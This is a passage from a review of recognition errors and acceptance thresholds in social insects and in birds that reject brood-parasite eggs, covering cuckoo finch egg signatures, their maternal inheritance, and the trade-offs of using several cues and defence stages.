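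Chapman and colleagues studied the threat from workers that enter other hives to lay eggs. When a colony loses its queen, its own workers begin to lay, and workers from other hives can come in and lay too. The researchers therefore predicted that guards in queenless colonies would be stricter. They removed the queen from some colonies and presented the guards with both nestmates and strangers. Queenless colonies accepted significantly fewer strangers than nestmates, while colonies with a queen did not clearly distinguish between them. The researchers took this as broad support for their prediction.

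The support is weaker than it sounds, because the prediction concerns the difference between the two kinds of colony, and when the researchers compared them directly, they found no significant difference in how many ordinary strangers each accepted. The experiment had only nine colonies and little statistical power. Later in the experiment, queenless colonies were more likely than the others to accept strangers from other queenless hives, even though many of these strangers could lay eggs.

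Paper wasps change how they treat strangers when only the setting changes. Starks, Fischer and colleagues (1998), in *Context-dependent nestmate discrimination in the paper wasp, Polistes dominulus*, watched wasps in pairs and in threes, away from their nests. The wasps' aggression toward strangers depended on whether another nestmate or a piece of their own nest was present. The theory predicts tolerance away from the nest, where a stranger has nothing to steal and accepting it does little harm. It predicts less tolerance when a familiar companion or a fragment of nest suggests that the colony is close by.

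### How often the predictions hold

Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's 1989 models, 45 of which drew predictions directly from the models. The results agreed with the predictions in 79.5% of these, partly agreed in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. These percentages correspond to 35, 5 and 4 papers out of 44, so one of the 45 seems to be missing from the count.

The review counts a small experiment as much as a large one, because there were too few studies of each kind to combine in a formal meta-analysis. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish failed predictions. More than three-quarters of the 45 papers dealt with the simplest guard model. The cues often changed along with the threshold, so a result that agreed with the prediction did not always separate a shift in the threshold from a change in the cues.

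Several of the failures involve both kinds of error. Maria Cristina Lorenzi studied paper wasps whose colonies had been taken over by *Polistes atrimandibularis*, a parasite whose queen copies her hosts' odour. Workers in these colonies meet more unrelated wasps, so the theory predicts that they should become stricter. They made more acceptance errors and more rejection errors than other wasps. Moving a single threshold cannot increase both, so the workers' discrimination must have got worse. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may be manipulating its hosts' recognition system.

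Researchers moved resin, a source of the colony's odour, from one stingless bee hive to another. Rejection errors increased in some cases and acceptance errors in others, without any drop in the other type of error. The six hives varied so much that some unmeasured factor may have been involved.

The grey shrike-thrush, an Australian songbird, has to tell the songs of its own species from imitations by the superb lyrebird. It discriminated better when it heard the imitation among the lyrebird's other songs. Without those songs, it accepted more imitations. The theory predicts that it should then also have rejected fewer genuine songs, but it did not. The lyrebird's other songs may have acted as an additional cue that made genuine and mimicked songs easier to tell apart, instead of moving the threshold.

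### Brown eggs and blue eggs

Most tests assume that a bird responds to the size of a mismatch, whatever its direction. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, using 82 blackbird nests in the Czech Republic and 52 American robin nests in New York State. They painted some model eggs in the natural colours of bird eggs, from blue-green to brown, and others in artificial colours from green to purple. They measured how far each colour was from that of the host's own eggs in "just noticeable differences", each the smallest difference a bird could detect in ideal conditions.

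Robins rejected an estimated 78% of eggs that were browner than their own and less than 1% of eggs that were bluer. Blackbirds rejected an estimated 87% of browner eggs and 66% of bluer ones. The size of the colour difference predicted rejection poorly, and blackbirds were, if anything, less likely to reject eggs that differed more from their own. On the artificial scale, neither species showed a consistent preference. Ruiz-Raya and Soler list similar biases against brown eggs in mockingbirds, common redstarts and great reed warblers.

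The bias makes sense for robins. The cowbirds that parasitise them lay eggs about four units browner than robin eggs, and the robins' threshold was about one unit browner than their own eggs. An unusually blue egg is more likely to be a robin's than a cowbird's, so tolerating it is reasonable. The bias is harder to explain in the town blackbirds, since cuckoos do not parasitise them and the main threat is an egg from another blackbird.

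A bird's bias can also mislead researchers. If they tested robins only with eggs that were too blue, they would find almost no rejection at any level of risk and might conclude that the robins' threshold never shifts.

### When rejection doesn't change, or changes for another reason

A shift in threshold is hard to detect in species that reject nearly everything or nearly nothing. Jiang, Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, put quail eggs in the nests of azure-winged magpies in north-eastern China before and after the cuckoos returned in May. The magpies rejected 13 of 16 eggs before the cuckoos arrived and 15 of 15 afterwards. The researchers report no significant effect, but even rejecting every egg was not enough to produce one, so this experiment could not have detected an increase. Quail eggs also look very different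 from magpie eggs, and a closer match might have left more room for rejection to increase. The researchers had seen no parasitism at the site for at least three years, so the cuckoos' return may have signalled little added risk to these magpies.

In *The sight of an adult brood parasite near the nest is an insufficient cue*, researchers placed a model greater honeyguide, a brood parasite of little bee-eaters, near the bee-eaters' nests and added a foreign egg. The bee-eaters mobbed the honeyguide in 10 of 19 trials and never mobbed a model of a harmless barbet, so they evidently recognised the threat. However, none of them rejected the egg. Earlier work had found that little bee-eaters rarely reject eggs at all.

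Green-backed tits start rejecting foreign eggs when incubation begins, but this change probably has nothing to do with their acceptance threshold. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, put a white egg in 16 nests while the female was still laying. None of the females rejected it before the clutch was complete, but 15 did once incubation had begun. In 13 other nests given the egg only during incubation, 12 females rejected it. Cuckoos usually lay while the host is laying, so a threshold that followed the risk would be strictest at that stage. But a female tit covers her eggs with nest material until the clutch is complete, probably to hide them from predators, so she cannot see the foreign egg.

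A constant rate of rejection can be ambiguous too. In *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that this cuckoo host still recognised model eggs after its chicks had hatched. A cuckoo egg laid that late is unlikely to do much harm, which would favour tolerance. But most of the host's own eggs have hatched by then, so rejecting an odd egg carries little risk. These two effects shift the best threshold in opposite directions, so the theory makes no clear prediction without estimates of their sizes.

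### Telling a moved threshold from other changes

An animal may reject less often because its threshold has moved, because it has become worse at telling the difference, or because it is less willing or able to act on what it notices. Measuring both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections can help to separate the first two explanations, as with the honeybee guards in plastic arenas.

In another experiment, individual honeybee guards became stricter within 15 minutes. Their acceptance of nestmates fell from 83% to 55%, and their acceptance of strangers fell from 67% to 43%. In standard deviations, acceptance fell by 0.83 for nestmates and 0.62 for strangers. The two falls would have been equal if only the threshold had moved. Most of the change was therefore a shift in the threshold, with a small loss of discrimination (d fell from about 0.5 to 0.3).

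Egg experiments rarely allow this calculation, because birds seldom throw out their own eggs and researchers usually test only one or two types of foreign egg. It would be better to test eggs with several degrees of mismatch. Hanley and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance of rejection at each colour and defined the threshold as the point where it reached 50%. Repeating this at high and low risk would show what had changed. A moved threshold would shift the whole curve sideways, while poorer discrimination would make it less steep. If the birds were less willing to act, the top of the curve would drop, and even the strangest eggs would often stay in the nest. The model eggs at Wicken Fen were all non-mimetic, so the fall in rejection there from 75% to 25% could be either a sideways shift or a lower top.

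Watching the birds can help tell these apart. Ruiz-Raya and Soler recommend filming nests, since hosts peck only at experimental eggs, so pecking is good evidence that they have recognised one. Time spent inspecting the clutch is harder to interpret, because a bird may look for longer either to see the difference or to decide what to do about it. The warblers Lindholm studied at Wicken Fen went on to reject the eggs they had pecked, while those at Llangorse Lake and Pannel Valley often gave up. The birds at these sites therefore differed at least partly in how much effort they would put into removing an egg they had recognised.

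Reeve's theory counts that effort as a disadvantage of rejection, so a reluctant bird can still be behaving as the theory predicts. The theory cannot explain a bird that wants to remove an egg but physically can't. In *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision of Rejection?*, Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015) examined this in blackbirds by making foreign eggs heavier without changing how they looked. The blackbirds accepted some heavy eggs that they had recognised as foreign. An experimenter who uses solid or heavy model eggs may therefore record tolerance in a bird that would have thrown out a real cuckoo's egg.

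## How do host egg signatures and parasite forgeries evolve against each other?

A host can become stricter within days, but a female lays the same kind of egg all her life. The eggs of both hosts and parasites change only over many generations. This change usually begins when hosts throw out eggs that look different from their own. Parasites whose eggs happen to resemble the host's then have more surviving young, so the mimicry improves and the separation, d, shrinks.

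Hosts can evolve to notice smaller differences between eggs or to lay more varied eggs, according to *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011). Variety helps most if eggs are alike within a clutch and differ between females. Biologists call this kind of egg appearance an *egg signature*, and a parasite's imitation of it a forgery. Uniform clutches reduce the variation among a female's own eggs, and differences between females leave most forgeries far from any one female's template of what her eggs look like.

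Signatures work because a parasite cannot adjust her eggs to the nest. A female cuckoo finch lays one type of egg for life. Spottiswoode and Stevens reported in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (2012) that she does not seek out nests where the eggs look like hers. She therefore depends on chance matches.

The cuckoo finch's hosts in Zambia have evolved two defences, more varied eggs and better detection of foreign ones. Tawny-flanked prinias lay white, blue, red or olive-green eggs with many different markings. Red-faced cisticolas lay less varied eggs but notice smaller differences. The two defences were equally successful in experiments, according to the University of Cambridge. The rattling cisticola combines them, and cuckoo finches no longer parasitise it, though a single species is weak evidence that the combination drove them off.

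### How often does a forgery match?

If hosts have *n* equally common signatures and a parasite lays in nests at random, her egg matches with probability 1/*n*. More generally, let *pᵢ* be the share of hosts with signature *i*, and *qᵢ* the share of parasites that forge it. The chance that a random forgery matches a random nest is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ* over all signatures. If both sides have the same frequencies, the chance becomes the sum of *pᵢ*², which is smallest, at 1/*n*, when all signatures are equally common.

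| Shares of signatures among hosts | Shares among forgeries | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Three, equally common | Any mixture of the three | 33% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 38% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 29% |
| Six, equally common | Any mixture of the six | 17% |

In the second row, a parasitised host receives a matching egg half the time if it has the most common signature, but only a fifth of the time if it has the rarest. Hosts with the rarest signature therefore raise more young, and that signature spreads. A new signature that no parasite forges does best. This is *negative frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type does better the rarer it is.

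A forgery's success depends on how common the matching signature is among hosts. As the rare signature spreads, its forgery succeeds in more nests and spreads too. The third row shows a moment before the forgery has spread, when half the hosts have a signature that only a fifth of parasites forge. Parasites then do worse than they would against three equally common signatures. If a forgery disappears, hosts with the matching signature flourish, and any parasite that starts laying it again will do well. Selection can keep both sides diverse in this way, although a small population may still lose a rare type by chance.

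Similar reasoning explains why some animals look so different from one another even without parasites. Dale, Lank and Reeve (2001), in *Signaling Individual Identity versus Quality*, modelled groups in which an animal suffers when others confuse it with a neighbour. In a group where a share *q* of the animals are red and the rest yellow, each animal meets *n* others and loses *c* in fitness for every one that shares its colour. A red animal's fitness is 1 − *cnq*, and a yellow one's is 1 − *cn*(1 − *q*). The rarer colour always does better, so the population settles at half of each. With *s* colours, each settles at a share of 1/*s*.

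If being red also reduces fitness by *a*, perhaps because predators see red more easily, the share of red animals settles at (*cn* − *a*)/(2*cn*). With *c* at 0.001, *n* at 100 and *a* at 0.05, a quarter of the animals are red. If *a* is 0.1 or more, red cannot spread. Dale and colleagues therefore expected signals of identity to reduce fitness only slightly, unlike signals of quality, which are reliable because weak animals cannot bear the burden of producing them. They also expected identity signals to vary widely, often with several distinct types, and to have little to do with the animal's condition. The breeding plumage of ruffs and red-billed queleas fits this description, while that of house finches looks more like a signal of quality.

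In this model, the even mixture of plumage colours is stable because a colour becomes a disadvantage as soon as it is common. A common egg signature, however, becomes a disadvantage only once parasites have evolved to forge it. Because of this delay, a signature can keep spreading after its advantage should have ended, and frequencies may cycle without settling. Spottiswoode and Stevens cite models by Fugo Takasu in which egg appearance oscillates indefinitely.

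### Near-perfect forgeries that mostly fail

The African cuckoo's eggs are among the best forgeries known, but its host, the fork-tailed drongo, still seems to reject most of them. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured eggs of both species in southern Zambia. The average background colours differed by 0.12 just noticeable differences, far too little for a drongo to see. Only one measure of pattern differed significantly, a combination of how much of the shell the markings cover and how they are spread. A statistical classifier given each egg's colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A similar classifier correctly identified 87% of cuckoo finch eggs and 73% of prinia eggs.

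Drongo eggs vary greatly from one female to another, from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched. For every colour and pattern trait that Lund and colleagues measured, more than 69% of the variation was between clutches. This implies that another drongo's egg will typically differ from a female's average egg at least 2.3 times as much as her own eggs do. The same would be true of the egg of a parasite that mimicked drongo eggs perfectly but chose nests at random.

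To find out what drongos reject, researchers swapped one egg in each of 114 nests for an egg from another drongo. They chose close matches where they could, because drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen eggs, leaving too few acceptances to compare. The drongos rejected 76 eggs and accepted 38. The overall difference between the foreign egg and the host's own, across five measures of pattern, predicted these decisions better than any single trait. This makes sense if the cuckoo's eggs have no consistent flaw, since the trait that reveals the forgery may then differ from nest to nest.

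Lund and colleagues then fitted a curve relating this distance to the chance of rejection. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and used the curve to predict that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs laid at random. The figure is not an observed rejection rate, and it is based on 28 cuckoo eggs and a curve that explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' responses.

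A second calculation tested whether signatures were responsible. The same curve predicted only 35.9% rejection if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg. The difference between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because both come from the same eggs and the same curve.

The higher rejection rate is hard to reconcile with how common African cuckoos are. At that rate, a female that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 accepted. About a fifth of drongo nests survive, so she would raise one fledgling every four years, or about two in her lifetime. Those two would replace her and her mate only if both survived to breed. The researchers suggest that drongos at this site may be unusually well defended, and that cuckoos arriving from elsewhere may make up the losses. If the model overestimates rejection, that would also help explain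 the discrepancy.

### Signatures across hosts and over time

If good mimicry selects for signatures, the hosts whose eggs are mimicked best should have the most recognisable eggs. Stoddard, Kilner and Town (2014) tested this in *Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures*, using hundreds of eggs from eight hosts of the common cuckoo. Their program, NaturePatternMatch, finds distinctive features in one image and searches for them in others, much as face-recognition software does. As predicted, the hosts that cuckoos mimic most closely had the most recognisable patterns. One of these hosts was the brambling, a finch whose eggs have distinctive blotches.

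A comparison of eight species cannot show whether recognisable host eggs or better parasite mimicry came first. Recognisable eggs let a host reject parasite eggs more accurately, which selects for better mimicry, so either trait could have driven the other, or both could have driven each other.

Theory had predicted that a good signature would be consistent within a clutch, distinctive to each female and visually complex. The University of Cambridge reported that some of the eight hosts have two of these features but none has all three. Kilner's explanation is that a signature with all three would be too complicated for the host to recognise easily.

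Old egg collections provide more direct evidence of change. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 2007–2009 with others collected in the same part of Zambia, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Each species' eggs had become more varied, covering nearly four times as much of the range of colours that birds can distinguish, after the researchers allowed for the larger recent samples. Olive-green eggs had become much more common among prinias, and cuckoo finch eggs had changed from mostly red to mostly blue.

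If parasites follow their hosts closely, their eggs should match host eggs from their own time better than those from another time. The older prinia eggs were closer in colour to the older cuckoo finch eggs than to the recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were only slightly closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs than to older ones, and the difference was significant in just a quarter of repeated tests with smaller, equal samples. Hosts and parasites of the same period matched better in the past than they do now, so the prinias may be diversifying faster than the cuckoo finches can follow.

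Neither species laid eggs of the average colour. Spottiswoode and Stevens speculate that colours have been spreading outwards from that average. Eventually so few parasites may lay average-looking eggs that a prinia laying one would be safe, and the range of colours would then shrink again. Two periods are not enough to demonstrate such a cycle. The evidence is also correlational, and there is no unparasitised population for comparison, though fading in the collection could hardly have turned blue eggs red.

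Markings changed less uniformly, with some traits becoming more varied and others less. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) tracked pattern complexity in 576 eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias use the difference to reject forgeries. Complexity increased over the 50 years, but the two species' eggs became no harder to tell apart. The researchers conclude that prinia eggs have been evolving away from cuckoo finch eggs about as fast as cuckoo finch eggs have been approaching them. However, the data don't establish that the rates were equal. The best estimate was that cuckoo finch eggs changed faster, and the difference narrowly missed significance in one version of the analysis.

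### Signatures that fall into distinct types

In the egg-swapping experiments that Dixit and colleagues published in 2026, zitting cisticolas made few errors of either kind, apparently because their eggs come in distinct types. A trait is *categorical* if its distribution has two or more peaks with few eggs in between, and *continuous* if it forms a single spread. The researchers checked the distribution of every trait that helped predict rejection in four cuckoo finch hosts. In zitting cisticolas, background colour, marking darkness and marking size each formed two clusters. These combine into six types rather than eight because no female lays eggs with large dark markings. Prinias and red-faced cisticolas had only continuous traits. Croaking cisticolas had two clusters of background colour, but their markings varied continuously.

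If hosts lay *n* equally common types of egg, a host that judges purely by type accepts a random forgery only when it matches the host's own type. The probability of this is 1/*n*, or about 17% for six types. If parasites lay in a share *P* of nests, acceptance errors occur in *P*/*n* of all nests. Dixit and colleagues combined their model of zitting cisticola behaviour with measurements of 34 cuckoo finch eggs from cisticola nests, and predicted an acceptance error rate of 15%, close to the 17% for six types. For prinias, the predicted rate was 35%.

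Distinct egg types can reduce a host's errors even if she knows nothing about them and simply applies a threshold. Consider two hypothetical host populations in which egg colour has a standard deviation of 1. Colours in the first form a bell curve, while those in the second fall into two sharp, equally common types two units apart. A female that accepts anything within 1.5 units of her own colour will accept 71% of random foreign eggs in the first population but only 50% in the second, where all eggs of the other type are out of range. If she accepts only eggs within 0.5 units, she will accept 28% in the first population and still 50% in the second, so the advantage reverses. Two types therefore help a host whose own eggs vary enough that she has to be fairly tolerant.

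Simulations by Dixit and colleagues, which allowed some variation within each type, gave the same pattern. At intermediate thresholds, hosts with two types of egg made fewer acceptance errors than hosts with continuous variation, and no more rejection errors. A host that loosens its threshold into the gap between the two types accepts few additional foreign eggs and rejects fewer of its own.

In a second set of simulations, hosts with two egg types rejected eggs purely by type. They made no rejection errors, but only because the simulations assumed that a clutch never contains more than one type. The field evidence on rejection errors is mixed. Zitting cisticolas hardly ever threw out their own eggs, yet the model fitted to their behaviour predicted an error rate of 11%, barely lower than for croaking cisticolas. The birds may use cues that the researchers did not measure, or a foreign egg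 may distract them from an unusual egg of their own. The evidence that types reduce acceptance errors is stronger.

Other hosts may not have evolved distinct types because natural selection acts on individual females, not on the population's overall mix of eggs. If parasites also lay distinct types, a host whose eggs fall between two of them matches no forgery. Her descendants would multiply and fill the gap, even though the loss of distinct types could leave the population as a whole making more errors. Dixit and colleagues do not know whether zitting cisticolas will eventually lose their distinct types this way. Genetics may slow the change, because distinct types usually depend on a few genes with large effects, while continuous variation depends on many genes with small effects.

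### What a parasite can and cannot copy

Cuckoo finches do not lay olive-green eggs, although these have become common among prinias and a forgery should succeed. The way cuckoo finches inherit egg colour may explain this. In a parasite species that uses several hosts, a female adapted to prinias might mate with a male raised by cisticolas, and his genes could spoil their daughters' mimicry. In 1933 the geneticist Reginald Punnett proposed that the genes for mimicry are on the W chromosome, which in birds passes only from mother to daughter. If so, it would not matter which host raised the father.

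Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, confirmed that cuckoo finches inherit mimicry through their mothers. They traced maternal lineages using mitochondrial DNA, which birds also inherit only from the mother. Each lineage matched one kind of host egg without exception, and the lineages that use prinias separated from those that use cisticolas about 2.3 million years ago. The researchers found no such division in the rest of the genome, so cuckoo finches raised by different hosts must interbreed freely.

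The same arrangement makes new combinations of genes difficult. Chromosomes inherited from both parents exchange segments, which brings together genes from different ancestors, but nearly all of the W passes down as a single block. One lineage that parasitises prinias lays blue to white eggs, and another lays red to white ones. An olive-green shell needs both the blue and the red pigment. A cuckoo finch cannot inherit one from each parent, but a prinia apparently can, since Spottiswoode and colleagues found no link between maternal lineage and egg colour in 121 females. Punnett had produced chickens that laid olive eggs by crossing breeds with blue and red ones.

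This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the W passes down as a block and the usual methods cannot identify which of its genes affect colour. Olive-green prinia eggs have also spread only recently, so cuckoo finches may not have caught up yet. Not every difference between the two species' eggs reflects a genetic limit. Prinia eggs have fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack. In *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, researchers painted scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs and found that prinias ignore them, so cuckoo finches would gain nothing by copying them.

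The genetics also complicates the idea of endless cycles. Takasu's model produces oscillations only if hosts are more varied than parasites and egg traits do not pass solely through the mother. Prinias are more varied than cuckoo finches, and their egg traits do not pass solely through the mother, but the 2022 results show that the cuckoo finch's do.

Female common cuckoos inherit the background colour of their eggs almost entirely from their mothers, while the markings depend more on genes from both parents, according to an analysis of about 300 genomes described in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025). A daughter whose father grew up with another host could therefore lay eggs with the right background but less suitable markings. Maternal inheritance can also carry a successful colour into a new population intact. According to *Ancient origin and maternal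 inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs*, blue eggs belong to a lineage about 2.6 million years old that probably arose in Asia and spread west as its females bred with European males.

The W chromosome can gain genetic material from other chromosomes. In the common cuckoo, a gene that may affect egg colour appears to have moved there from a chromosome that both parents pass on. Such transfers could give a maternal lineage variation that it could otherwise gain only by mutation.

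## Do more cues and more stages of defence make mimicry harder?

A cuckoo finch egg of the right colour may still have markings that are too large or too concentrated at one end. A host that compares several traits at once can detect such an egg even if no single trait gives it away. A host may also get several chances to stop a parasite, since it can drive off the adult, throw out the egg or refuse to raise the chick. Each of these stages is a new decision with its own errors, unlike an extra cue, which improves a decision the host is already making.

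### Several cues in one decision

Suppose a host compares an egg with its template on several traits and adds up the evidence. If the traits vary independently among its own eggs, and mimics differ from them by d₁, d₂ and so on in standard deviations, the combined separation is

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

Four traits with a separation of 1 each give a combined separation of 2. A host that uses all four and rejects 5% of its own eggs will accept 36% of mimics, compared with 74% if it uses only one trait.

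Correlated traits add less because they partly repeat the same information. If the host's own darker eggs also tend to have heavier markings, an egg with both features is hardly more suspicious than an egg with one. If *n* traits each have a separation of d₁ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the combined separation is d₁√(n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). In the example with four traits, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the combined separation from 2 to 1.26, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.04.

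This formula assumes that mimics differ from the host's eggs in the direction in which the traits usually vary together. A strong correlation makes an egg easier to detect if it breaks that pattern, for example by being too dark but too lightly marked.

Egg signatures are also harder to forge when their traits vary independently from one female to the next. If two traits each have three equally common forms and vary independently, there are nine kinds of egg, and a random forgery matches one nest in nine. If one trait determines the other, there are only three kinds of egg, and the forgery matches one nest in three.

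Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured this unpredictability as *entropy*. For normally distributed traits, leaving out a constant,

H = Σ ln σᵢ + ½ ln |R|

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of trait *i* across females. |R|, the determinant of the correlation matrix, is 1 if the traits are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as one becomes predictable from the others. Entropy therefore rises if each trait varies more or if the traits become less correlated. The need for camouflage or a strong shell may limit how much any one trait can vary, but the traits can still occur in less predictable combinations.

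Caves and colleagues compared nine traits of colour, brightness and pattern in 12 parasitised and 10 unparasitised species of African warblers and weavers. Entropy was 1.04 units higher in the parasitised species, after adjustment for differences between the two families. The researchers attribute this mainly to lower correlations between traits. Parasitism had a statistically stronger association with lower correlations than with greater variation in individual traits, and the association with correlations held however they defined "parasitised". But lower correlations contributed only about 0.40 units of the difference and greater variation contributed 0.63, so both seem to matter.

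How a host combines its cues may also affect how fast parasites can adapt. *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* (Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom, 2012) models a species that processes information and an adversary that evolves to manipulate it. If each small improvement in mimicry benefits the parasite, mimicry can improve one step at a time. More complex decision rules can produce a "rugged" fitness landscape, in which some intermediate steps make the parasite worse off.

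Suppose a host species lays either blue eggs with large markings or white eggs with small ones, and rejects every other combination. A parasite that mimics the blue type would have to change both traits at once to mimic the white type, since changing only one would produce an egg that no host accepts. This slows the parasite's evolution but does not rule out an eventual match.

### Do hosts use the most informative traits?

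A trait is most useful for detecting parasites if it varies little within a clutch and parasites copy it badly. In experiments first published in 2010, Spottiswoode and Stevens tested whether tawny-flanked prinias rely on such traits. They put another prinia's egg in each of 125 nests, and the prinias rejected 63 of the eggs. Colour predicted rejection, and so did three pattern traits: the size of the markings, how far one size dominates, and how unevenly the markings are spread between the two ends of the egg.

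Cuckoo finch eggs differ from prinia eggs in all three of these pattern traits and in one aspect of colour, so prinias seem to use the cues that best reveal a parasite. However, they ignore the scribbles that only their own eggs have. The traits are nearly independent, with a typical pair sharing only about 2% of their variation. But colour and pattern together explained only 27% of the variation in the prinias' decisions.

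Other cuckoo finch hosts use different cues. In red-faced cisticolas, a combination of colour and the contrast between markings and background predicted egg rejection. Parasite eggs also differed from the cisticolas' own eggs in three other traits. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no sign that the birds used these traits, but with only 59 trials, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Rattling cisticolas relied on colour and marking size.

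Barn swallows lay white eggs with dark red spots, and they use the spots to recognise their eggs. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, drew spots on some white eggs, left others plain, and added them to nests on Hainan Island in China. The swallows rejected the spotted eggs less often than the plain ones. Egg shape, round or oval, made no clear difference. Earlier studies of other hosts disagree about whether size, colour or spots matter most. They may disagree because each host relies on whichever feature its own parasite copies badly, but the studies also used different kinds of test egg.

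### From the adult cuckoo to the fledgling

A host's earliest defence is to keep the parasite from laying. According to *Frontline defences against cuckoo parasitism in the large-billed gerygones*, this can save the entire clutch, unlike rejecting an egg or chick later.

Many hosts mob adult cuckoos. Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012) showed superb fairy-wrens, which are small Australian songbirds, a freeze-dried bronze-cuckoo and a harmless honeyeater (*Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*). The fairy-wrens mobbed the cuckoo intensively at two sites with many cuckoos, but reacted to it about as little as to the honeyeater at two sites where cuckoos were rare. They had probably learned to recognise cuckoos, because all four sites lay within a few kilometres of one another and birds that had already met cuckoos mobbed the specimen even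 where there were none. The experiment did not measure how many cuckoos the fairy-wrens kept out.

Mobbing carries its own risk, because a host may mistake a dangerous hawk for a cuckoo and approach it. The common cuckoo looks very like a sparrowhawk, at least to human eyes, and *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* describes this resemblance as Batesian mimicry.

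If the parasite manages to lay, its egg has to pass as the host's. Spottiswoode and Stevens paired random cuckoo finch eggs with random prinia eggs and used their experimental results to predict how the prinias would respond. The predicted chance of rejection averaged 49%, but ranged from 5% to almost 100% depending on how closely the eggs matched.

Some hosts that accept cuckoo eggs reject the chicks. Superb fairy-wrens sometimes desert the nest after a bronze-cuckoo chick has evicted their own young. They save none of that brood but gain time to raise another. Langmore and colleagues report that females that have already raised their own young make fewer mistakes than inexperienced ones. Rejection also depends on whether adult cuckoos are in the area.

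Large-billed gerygones, another Australian host, drag the cuckoo chick out of the nest. Their relatives in New Caledonia, fan-tailed gerygones, usually remove the cuckoo chick within 24 hours of hatching. Chicks do not yet have distinctive begging calls at that age, so *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* suggests that the parents recognise the cuckoo by sight. Cuckoo and host chicks differ in how much down they have and where it grows.

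Hosts may also scrutinise a young cuckoo after it leaves the nest. Babblers in Africa feed fledgling Levaillant's cuckoos for several weeks. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026) analysed the cuckoos' calls in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*. When cuckoos raised by brown babblers called between feeds, a statistical classifier assigned 91% of the calls to brown babblers rather than to other hosts. The calls these cuckoos made while being fed were closer to those of a different babbler species, and cuckoos raised by that species sounded little like their hosts.

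Redondo and colleagues also saw babblers attack fledgling cuckoos, so a matching call may make babblers more likely to tolerate a cuckoo. They did not test whether babblers attack more when the match is poor. They treated each call as an independent observation, although many came from the same bird, which makes the similarity look more certain than it is.

A parasite whose host used every stage of defence would need several kinds of mimicry, because an egg that closely resembles the host's does not help the chick that hatches from it. But the cases above come from different hosts, so their success rates cannot simply be multiplied.

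### What five checks cost

Suppose a receiver runs five independent checks and accepts only individuals that pass them all. Each check lets through half of the mimics and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine partners. About 3% of mimics (0.5⁵) pass all five checks, but the receiver also rejects 23% of genuine partners (1 − 0.95⁵).

If the five checks all measure the same thing, the last four change nothing. The receiver still accepts half of the mimics and rejects 5% of genuine partners. Partly correlated checks give intermediate results. The table assumes that each check compares a normally distributed score with a threshold, and that the scores have the same correlation among mimics as among genuine partners.

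| Correlation between checks | Mimics that pass all five | Genuine partners lost | Mimics accepted with one combined score that rejects 5% of genuine partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 17% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the receiver adds the five scores together and makes a single decision. If the checks are independent, it accepts slightly fewer mimics than with five separate decisions and rejects 5% of genuine partners instead of 23%. A genuine partner that does badly on one check can make up for it on the others. If the checks are partly correlated, the receiver accepts more mimics than with separate decisions, but only because it rejects far fewer genuine partners. If it rejected 17% of them, as it does with separate decisions, it would accept about 12% of mimics.

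Adding checks can leave a guard worse off, even if the checks take no effort. For example, the guard that gains 1 from each genuine partner and loses 3 to each mimic does best with two independent checks if 10% of individuals are mimics, and with five if 40% are. At 10%, five checks leave it worse off than one.

A host must decide about the egg before it sees the chick, so it cannot combine the evidence from all stages into one score, but it can use what it learns at one stage in the next. In an experiment in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, prinias rejected a foreign egg in about 60% of trials after seeing a model of a female cuckoo finch or of the female bishop, a harmless bird that looks like her, but in only 39% after seeing a male bishop. The stages therefore depend on one another, because a parasite that lays unseen also escapes the stricter inspection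 of its egg.

### When one defence weakens selection for another

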